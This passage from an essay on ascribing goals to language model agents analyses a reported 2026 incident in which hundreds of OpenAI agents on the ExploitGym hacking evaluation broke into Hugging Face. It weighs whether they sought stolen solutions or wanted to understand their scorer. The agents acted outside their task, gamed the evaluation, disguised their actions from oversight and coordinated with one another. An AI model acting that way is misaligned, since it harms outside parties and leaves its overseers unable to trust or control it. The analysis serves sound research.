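If we predict that a model will do whatever it can to reach its goal, we will often expect too much. We also need to know what might distract it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that its agent wasn't disrupted by changes to a grid that made it no harder, or by intermediate goals that it had to reach first. But cues that looked like goals and had nothing to do with the task did affect the agent.

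*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) looks for mismatches between what an agent believes and what it does. The agent moved around a grid described to it in text. The researchers estimated its beliefs about the grid from its internal states and its own reports, and inferred its preferences from its behaviour. They then checked whether each move made sense given those beliefs and preferences. They found that editing the internal states that most clearly recorded the agent's situation had much less effect than editing its written reasoning.

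These gaps are a problem for the intentional stance, which predicts that a system will act on its beliefs to get what it wants. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar "knowing-doing gap" in games. A model may say that two players should take turns, or what its opponent will do next, and then fail to act on it. An interpretationist could say that such a model doesn't believe what it says. That would fit Dennett's view, but then we couldn't find out what a model believes just by asking it.

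### Reading too much into behaviour

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn that researchers can easily ascribe goals where there are none. They compare research on whether AI systems "scheme" (secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend) with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. They say the ape researchers ascribed too many human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and had no strong theory of what they were looking for. They recommend that researchers studying scheming avoid these mistakes.

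The psychologist Herbert Terrace taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim, but came to doubt that Nim was using language. After studying film of Nim with his teachers, he concluded that Nim was mostly responding to signs they had just made, much as a language model responds to its prompt.

Summerfield and Luettgau, of the UK AI Security Institute, also took part in Slama's study of when preferences predict behaviour, the kind of experiment that could address their complaint about anecdotes. Its mixed results support their caution about ascribing goals, but also show that some ascribed preferences do predict behaviour.

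One answer to their warning is that refusing to ascribe goals can also lead to mistakes. If an agent's actions fit a goal that nobody gave it, an observer who explains each action as a quirk of the prompt may fail to predict the next one. A case from 2026 shows how hard it can be to choose the right goal to ascribe, even with a great deal of evidence.

### Two motives for one break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and several hundred of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder reported that they did this to steal solutions to the tasks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said they were looking for information they needed to complete the evaluation, which could mean the solutions or something else.

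*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, proposed a different motive, concluding that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the program that scored them worked. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

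Both motives explain the break-in, so the evidence has to come from the agents' other behavior. About two days before the attack, they had already found a general way to produce the right answers. Many were also very confident that their own tasks had no legitimate solution, and some tasks had accidentally been made impossible. Agents whose only goal was to get answers would have had little reason to continue. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, making the same point about the agents' continued coordination after they had the answers.

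The most telling evidence is that agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the answers, because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had seen an answer before finding it properly. The warning makes sense if the agents were worried about the scorer, but not if they were trying to steal answers.

The agents were wrong about this. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they had and passed. Someone who knew how the scorer worked, but not what the agents believed about it, would have predicted that they would submit and stop. To predict what they did, we have to ascribe a false belief to them, which they seem to have got from reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym.

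This also shows that the two accounts may disagree less about wants than they seem to. Under both, the agents ultimately wanted a passing score. The remaining difference is whether the agents thought a correct answer would be enough to get one.

Neither account fits all of the agents' behavior. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances, to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that unless it had already given up on passing. Many of the volunteers had little of their budget left or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they risked little. But METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", which may be a separate goal.

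The simpler rival explanations don't fit this case well. The agents recognised that the attack was outside the task they had been set, so they weren't just following the prompt. Imitation of the training text might explain why they wrote to one another like excited hackers, but it wouldn't lead us to expect them to avoid the answers. Saying that training built them to get high scores isn't a real rival explanation, for the same reason that saying a chess machine is "built to win" isn't.

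The agents' written reasoning is further evidence. A model's account of itself can be wrong, but there is some reason to take these accounts seriously. The agents worked hard to disguise their recorded actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't see it.

All of this comes from interpreting events after they happened. A stronger test would change the situation and see which account predicts the result:

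| What we change | If they wanted the answers | If they wanted to understand the scorer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give every agent its correct answer | They submit it and stop | They keep studying the scorer, and some avoid the answer |
| Convince them that the scorer checks only the answer | Those without an answer keep looking for one | They lose interest in the scorer |
| Let them choose between a file of solutions and the scorer's code | They open the solutions first | They open the code first |

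The first test happened more or less by accident, and the result favoured METR's account. METR couldn't run the others on the main model involved because OpenAI had withdrawn it, even from its own researchers. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. These agents ran on a model from the same family as some of the agents under investigation. The agreed scope also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, where the two motives would be most likely to lead to different behaviour.
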